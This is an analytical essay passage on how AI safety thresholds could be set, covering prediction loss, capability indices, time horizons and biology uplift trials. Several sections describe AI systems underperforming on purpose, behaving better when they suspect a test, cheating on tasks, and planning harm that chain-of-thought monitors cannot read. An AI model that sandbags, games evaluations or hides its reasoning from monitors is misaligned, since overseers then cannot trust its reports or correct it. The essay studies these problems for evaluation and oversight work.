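Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured loss on internal code kept out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra. Over that 10-point rise, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative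 abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The unreleased model's exact figure is 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the faster rate and almost a year and a half at the slower rate.

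Part of the bend may be an artefact. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the later models look weaker compared with GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small.

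Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do but, like Pachocki, named no figure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

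That condition points to a possible link between loss and danger. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning. A model with a lower loss may therefore be able to work out a harmful plan that no monitor can read. If OpenAI measured how often monitors miss such plans at each level of loss, it could begin to build a dose-response curve. The endpoint would be the failure of oversight, which is a step towards harm but may not lead to it, like the extra immune cells in the bisphenol A dispute.

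The landmarks on OpenAI's published curve are a weaker basis for a limit because they relate loss to ability only in retrospect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear.

### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

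Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but argues that basing a limit on it has three drawbacks.

The most basic limitation of prediction loss is that it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table lists OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

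| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Astra's figures show that loss and score are related over larger differences, so loss is some guide to ability. But it is too imprecise to separate similar models, which a limit has to do.

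The relationship between loss and ability has also changed. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the public index to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Loss is a much less useful proxy for danger if the effect of a given drop on ability depends on the year.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast models would keep improving under a fixed limit on prediction loss. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose developers had published the weights (the trained parameters). A linear formula using loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' index scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov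 concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading companies.

The rate of progress in Ivanov's data may not apply under a cap on prediction loss. Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so its gains could come faster than they did in that data. Or its gains might shrink without better pretrained models to build on. Even so, halving the speed of progress could be worthwhile if it gave safety researchers time to catch up. A limit on loss, much like a limit on computation, would hold ability steady only if someone kept tightening it.

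Developers also have no common text for measuring loss, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index, close to Astra's 176.4, but its loss was 0.237 and Astra's was 0.761. Nobody can tell from these figures which model predicts text better, and an industry-wide limit of 0.70 would be meaningless without a shared test text.

Models that split text into tokens differently can be compared by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind and tested every model on text published after its training data ended. The results correlated strongly whether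 the text was code, web pages or other material, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI's code test makes recent models look better than they are. To test the leading companies' models this way, an outside body would need to keep the test text secret and have access to each model before reinforcement learning.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they adjust the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format unfamiliar to the model. These changes need not weaken the finished product. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Because −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer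 loses almost nothing by reporting a bad figure. Faking a low score on ability tests is harder, because the developer must either sell a less capable product or lie about what its product can do.

A limit on prediction loss would give an AI developer an unusual incentive to make its model score worse. The developer could make a capable model register as a weak one, whereas a chemical company can't make a 5-milligram dose weigh 1 milligram. Outside auditors could look for some of these tricks if they had access to the training process as well as the finished model.

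As a third drawback, Kaplan expects developers to start from smaller pretrained models and apply more reinforcement learning instead, and argues that this could be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which such a mistake could occur. As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through later training together. In an automated audit, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, had a misalignment score of 3.19 (lower is better), followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

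Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. Fable 5.2 was also the model most often aware that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison shows only that models with stronger pretraining behaved better after similar later training, not that more reinforcement learning would make any one of them behave worse. The opposite danger, that better-pretrained models can hide more of their reasoning, is at least as well supported. Kaplan acknowledges this danger but expects the models that developers use as monitors to improve at the same time.

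Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with ability scores taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test the strongest models before release. This is more sensible than a limit on loss alone, but it leaves open how to combine the measures when their results conflict.

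### Capability indices and time horizons

A test score measures what a finished model can do, so it does reflect reinforcement learning. Any one test covers only a narrow range, however. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, combined about 40 tests and 200 models by assuming that each model has a single level of ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a. The expected score is then

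score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50%, and one with an ability of 1 scores 73%. Models with abilities of 5 and 6 score 99.3% and 99.8%. A one-unit gain in ability therefore raises the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but by less than half a point near the top.

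Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Such intervals are narrow compared with the uncertainty in a typical chemical limit, but they cover only the calculation, not the possibility that the tests are a poor sample of what matters.

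Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures. Those three were weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A model could rise ten points on the index through better programming without becoming any more useful to someone making a biological weapon. For weapons, a narrower test of the relevant skills is a better measure of dose, and trials with human participants are needed to connect its scores to harm.

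METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR estimates how long each of a range of tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them all, fits a curve of success against task length, and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In a simplified version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

h / (h + t)

where h is the time horizon. A model with a horizon of 4 hours would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

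The 50% success rate is a convention, and other rates give very different time horizons. On the same curve, the model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about two and a half minutes, but 10% of the time on 36-hour tasks. A company that wants dependable work cares about the 99% horizon. The 10% horizon matters more to a criminal who can try repeatedly without being caught, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. A safety threshold based on time horizon would therefore need to set the success rate according to the kind of harm.

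The developers' frameworks described earlier set no limit in index points or hours, but Anthropic has used its index as evidence about its threshold for automated research. Such an index suits that threshold because it can show a change in the speed of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method reliably detected a doubling of that speed within two or three months.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the yearly gain on its index had risen from about 15.5 points to 28.8 if it dated the change from one earlier model, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it dated the change from the next. The first is a 1.9-fold increase and the second is 4.3-fold, so the doubling that Anthropic's policy mentions falls between them. Anthropic did not treat the score as decisive. It attributed the gains that it could identify to human research and estimated that AI assistance had contributed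 less than a doubling. That explanation may well be right, but outsiders couldn't check it because Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive research.

Outsiders also can't reproduce Anthropic's index. *Epoch AI*, a set of online reference notes, says the index draws on hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Private tests are harder for other developers to train on, but the public has to trust the company that sets them.

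### Saturated tests and thresholds that no one can rule out

Tests become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a widely used test covering many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

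A test that has become too easy for a model sets a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. Suppose a model answers all 50 questions correctly. The calculation behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 94%. On a test with a slope of 1, this puts its ability at least 2.8 units above the test's difficulty.

Developers often use tests that are easier than causing the harm they are worried about. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide someone through making a weapon, so a low score rules out the danger. A high score doesn't establish it, because the real task also takes laboratory skill, materials and time. Once a model passes all the easy tests, the developer can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that they could not rule out a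 capability.

Treating an unresolved result as a crossed threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, is prudent, but it makes the start of safeguards depend partly on the quality of the tests. A developer with only easy tests would have to act early, while harder tests could let it keep ruling out danger for longer. A NOAEL has the opposite fault, because a poor animal study tends to permit a higher dose. The cautious rule gives developers who follow it a reason to build better tests, but it loses its effect if they come to treat "cannot rule out" as a routine phrase.

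Composite indices put off the problem by adding harder tests, but someone has to create those tests. Time horizons are expensive to extend, because timing a month-long task means paying skilled people to spend a month on it. The alternative is to estimate how long the task would take. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

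### Incomplete elicitation and models that suspect a test

Different testers can get different scores from the same model, because the score depends on how much effort they put into elicitation. They can write better instructions, supply tools, allow more attempts and build software that lets the model work through a long task. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, because a single forecast would not account for how well people had learned to use the models.

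Kaplan's comparison of companies has the same weakness. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the publicly available one, so some or all of Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over Astra may come from that difference.

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a dangerous model can pass a safety test. Users may also find better methods after the test and get more out of the same model. Chemical limits don't have this problem, because a measured dose does not become stronger when people learn new ways to use it. A capability threshold therefore needs a margin for improvements in elicitation, and developers could estimate its size by retesting old models with new methods. A year of results would show how much the original tests had missed, although the next improvement could be larger.

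More testing effort does not help if a model holds back on purpose. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might score low to avoid restrictions, or behave better than it otherwise would. If a model considers that it might be in a test in 95% of the runs of a behavioral evaluation, for example, the results might make its ordinary behavior look better than it is.

Finding that a model suspected a test in 95% of runs would not by itself show that its behaviour in tests was unrepresentative. The finding would bear directly on measures such as Kaplan's misalignment scores, but only indirectly on tests of ability. A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Researchers would need to know whether suspicion is more common in tests than in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test equally often when working for real customers, its behaviour in tests could still be a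 fair sample. But researchers would have only 5 runs in every 100 that show how the model behaves without suspicion. Since those runs may differ from the rest in other ways, comparing the two groups would not establish whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI review of this reasoning to help conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, which suggests that the model did not hide everything it did. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model's training, because test results alone were not enough.

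This check depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. As models become able to do more without visible reasoning, a low score becomes weaker evidence of low ability, and testers may need to assume a larger gap between measured and actual ability.

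## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people do harm

The developers' weapons thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help, which tests of the model alone can't measure. Researchers measure this by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then setting both the same task. The difference in their results is called the uplift. These trials are the closest AI counterpart to the pain studies behind robot force limits, because the data come from people and the researchers control what each person is exposed to.

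The pain studies produced a threshold for every volunteer, but an uplift trial usually compares only a group without a model and a group with one set of models, so it gives one point on a dose-response curve. Researchers also cannot let participants carry out the dangerous task itself. They substitute a harmless one, such as writing a plan or growing ordinary cells, and must judge how well success at it predicts success at the dangerous task.

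*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a technical term because the term doesn't specify what the researchers are estimating. If 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one, the uplift is 2 as a ratio and 10 percentage points as a difference. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the ratio is still 2, but the model adds one success per thousand people, compared with 100 per thousand in the first case.

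### Trials of written plans

In 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND published early trials based on written work. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Its participants used public models that refused some requests, so the result partly reflects the models' safeguards.

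Few developers followed with trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, credits only Anthropic with one.

To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. The uplift, or the ratio of the average score with the model to the score without it, was about 2.1 in both cases.

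### Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic had preregistered (recorded in advance) that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate a dangerous level of ability, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Its report on the trial added, based on "further threat analysis", that an uplift ratio of 5 or more in a real-world trial would create significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

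Anthropic has published little of the reasoning behind these numbers. It says it uses a probabilistic model to make its best estimates of how a trial result translates into real-world uplift, but its account of the trial does not describe the model. Outsiders therefore can't check why the lower limit is 2.8 instead of 2 or 4. Estimating harm from a ratio also requires knowing how many people would try and how many would succeed unaided.

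Anthropic applied real-world limits to written plans, so it would act on the same amount of uplift on paper as in reality. The company considered this cautious because a plan doesn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

These limits were already public when Anthropic reported its next trial, for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans. The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. The company reported uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, but that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for them. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards, and *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025)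 quotes its description of this step as "precautionary and provisional".

The upper threshold was unreachable in this trial because no plan can score more than 100%, which limits uplift over a control score of 25% to 4. The lower threshold of 2.8 corresponded to an average score of 70%. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative upper threshold. The groups' scores could not differ by that much either, so the figure probably refers to the earlier criterion of an 80% average score.

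We can't judge whether the results supported the conclusions without knowing how uncertain the results are, and Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define the figures after the ± signs. The table gives rough 95% intervals for two plausible meanings of those figures, assuming that each group had nine people and that the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed.

| Meaning of the ± figures | Uplift from Opus 4 (2.53) | Uplift from Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
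|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error for the group's average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Both intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true uplift was higher. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. The reassuring conclusion about Sonnet 4 is less secure, because the trial supports it only if the ± figures are standard deviations. Anthropic had other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4. But a rule that the upper confidence limit must be below 2.8 would have let outsiders check both decisions. Toxicologists follow the same principle by starting from the BMDL instead of the benchmark dose.

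The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the grading. Under a revised version of Deloitte's rubric, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. An increase of only 11% would have brought the Opus 4 result to 2.8.

Every participant in this trial made at least one critical error, so nobody in any group wrote a workable plan. The uplift of 2.53 therefore does not mean that two and a half times as many people would succeed, and the ratio of successes is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If ten people had Opus 4, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 26%, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

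### From computer tasks to the laboratory

Models have helped novices much more with questions and computer work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risk. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

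The same ten people worked on six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, worked on the other two sets, each either with or without models. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the first ten people. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the same models better could gain more from them.

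The largest laboratory trial used models of the same generation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, whom the research group Active Site recruited around Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

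Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five harmless tasks, such as growing cells, resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they blocked contact with outside helpers. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

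Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than a preregistered one.

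Both ranges end at 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in a real-world trial. The models participants could use included Opus 4, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 erred on the side of caution. But the margin is small, and with only nine successes in total, a simpler standard formula puts the upper limit for the main endpoint at 2.83. The trial also left out parts of the real task, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

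### Hands-on skill or bad advice

One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Many biologists attribute the gap between such scores and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing experiments. It fits this explanation that both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

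Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later found another cause when they read the participants' conversations with the models, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes. The models often gave wrong advice about the first step of one laboratory task, a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a workable approach. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task, so the hands-on part seems less difficult than a success rate of 12 out of 56 would imply.

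Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to show greater uplift. That is plausible, but their analysis can't be used to estimate how much greater, because some people who received better advice might have ignored it or failed later for other reasons.

The disagreement affects how much people setting a threshold should be reassured by novices' poor laboratory results. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The Active Site results partly support them, because more than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few novices in either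 group completed the whole core sequence. If bad advice was a large part of the reason, the success rate may rise as models improve.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which they take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. To test the relationship, researchers would have to randomly assign participants different amounts of help or models of different ability.

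### Trials with trained biologists

Trials with novices test whether a model could widen the pool of possible attackers, while other trials test whether it could make trained people more dangerous. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and Deloitte designed a rubric listing 18 critical errors, each of which would probably make the protocol fail. The table shows results for successive models, with uplift calculated against each trial's own control group.

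| Model | Uplift in score | Average critical errors out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 |

The trend resembles a dose-response curve with the model's ability as the dose, but the conditions changed between trials. The Opus 4 groups had two days, the Opus 4.5 groups had four, and the groups in the latest trial had three. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, perhaps because the conditions differed or because results vary by chance in groups of about ten.

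For Opus 4.5, Anthropic preregistered that an uplift above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical errors, would be an important signal of increasing ability. The measured uplift was 1.97, and the average was 5.8 critical errors. Without a confidence interval, readers can't tell whether the true uplift was below 2.

For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at fewer than 1.8 critical errors. The average was 4.3, well above the new threshold but low enough to have met the old one. Anthropic had warned that the old threshold was very conservative and might change, since even one critical error would probably ruin a protocol. It had also come to treat the trial as evidence about known weapons, for which the model already had safeguards, so the change may not have affected any decision. Still, the change shows a limit of preregistration, which prevents researchers from moving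 a threshold after seeing a result but not from choosing a different one for the next model.

The comparison groups also shrank or disappeared. The internet-only group in the Mythos Preview trial had six people. In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, but there was no comparison group, so graders had to judge how much the model had helped. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

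By June, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It still placed the model below its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

In September 2026, Anthropic described evaluating Mythos 5.1 through expert assessments and an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist.

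This design suits Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped, and five teams are too few to show that specialists and generalists perform equally well. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 remains below that threshold depends mostly on human-run tests, mainly ones in which experts and non-experts probed the model.

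### Cyber security

Cyber security has much less evidence from human participants. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and used an AI system in a national contest. The researchers compared this person's results with those of other competitors and concluded that AI may help beginners take part at a strategic level sooner. With one participant and no random assignment, the study can't separate the AI's contribution from the person's existing skills.

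Cyber security trials should be easier to make realistic than biological ones, because volunteers can attack copies of real software on isolated machines. But developers have mostly tested models working alone, as OpenAI did before it placed Astra at its Critical level. Testing this way is reasonable for a model that can complete an attack by itself, since a human partner adds little. For weaker models, or attacks that require people to choose targets and deceive staff, it doesn't show how much the model helps an attacker.

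### Volunteers and real attackers

Students paid by the hour may be a poor substitute for a determined group, which could work for years, recruit someone with training, and keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The Active Site participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Real attackers would probably succeed more often than the participants, with or without AI. The uplift from AI could be larger or smaller for them, because a skilled group may use a model better but also needs it less.

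*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, concludes that recruiting a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible. It recommends recording each person's background and studying how people and models work together, to help researchers judge who else the findings might apply to. This would help account for differences among the novices and biologists who volunteer, but it can't show how people with harmful intentions would behave.

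Trials can never use real harm as an endpoint, so researchers need endpoints that come earlier. Partial progress, like pain before injury, is common enough to measure when the final outcome is rare. Active Site divided its tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a greater share of the model group than of the control group had completed the step. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

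Partial progress can overstate or understate how much a model helps. Getting further doesn't matter if everyone fails at the last step, and in one laboratory task the model group led at every stage except completion. But small gains at each stage can also compound. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. The gains did not compound this way in the Active Site trial, where the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32.

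Preregistration matters more when a trial has so many possible endpoints. Hong and colleagues registered their main endpoint before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They relaxed the success criterion for one task after the trial ended, but still before they knew the groups, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either result.

### Keeping up with new models

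Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the Active Site trial, which ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By the end of 2026, the models tested were more than a year old. Uplift results can lose relevance while researchers are still analysing them, unlike a pain threshold measured in 2016, which still applies to people today.

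According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers commonly start with quick automated tests and comparisons with older models, and reserve human trials mainly for models that these tests can't clear. This saves time but postpones the trials until a model is already close to a threshold, when a delay would hurt the developer most.

Repeating one trial with each generation of models would provide more useful evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The tasks, time limits and grading would have to stay the same for the results to be comparable. Each repeat would also need a new internet-only group, because online resources change. If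 developers kept their older models available, a third group could use the 2025 models again. Comparing the groups would show how much of any increase came from better models and how much from people getting better at using them.

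## Expert estimates, risk models and incident records for AI

Even a perfect uplift trial would not show how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do. A risk model combines these quantities. Its builders split one route to harm into a chain of events, estimate a number for each, and multiply:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

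The chance of success is also a product, because an attacker has to complete every step. Each step's probability is the chance of completing it if the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year. They break in 50% of the time, take control of the network in 40% of those cases, and lock the victim's files in 50% of those, so 10% of attacks succeed. If each success does $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose an AI model raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success from 10% to 15%, and the damage per success by 10%. Though none of these changes is dramatic, together they raise the expected harm to about $238 million a year.

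The range around such an estimate can be very wide. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that each of the four factors is within a factor of three of its estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the product is within a factor of nine, or between $26 million and $2.1 billion. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because one expert is pessimistic about every factor, the range is $3 million to $19 billion. Analysts usually find the range by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

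### From test scores to probabilities

Attackers don't publish their success rates, so most of the numbers have to come from experts. The research organisation SaferAI began with one step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cyber security experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI. They also described five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

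The experts estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

The experts worked in two separate groups, where they each wrote down an estimate, discussed it and then revised it. For the fourth exercise, three experts in the first group started at 55%, 40% and 60% and ended at 60%, 55% and 60%. Two in the second group started at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. By the end, the first group thought the model would add 30 to 35 percentage points, and the second thought it would add 8.

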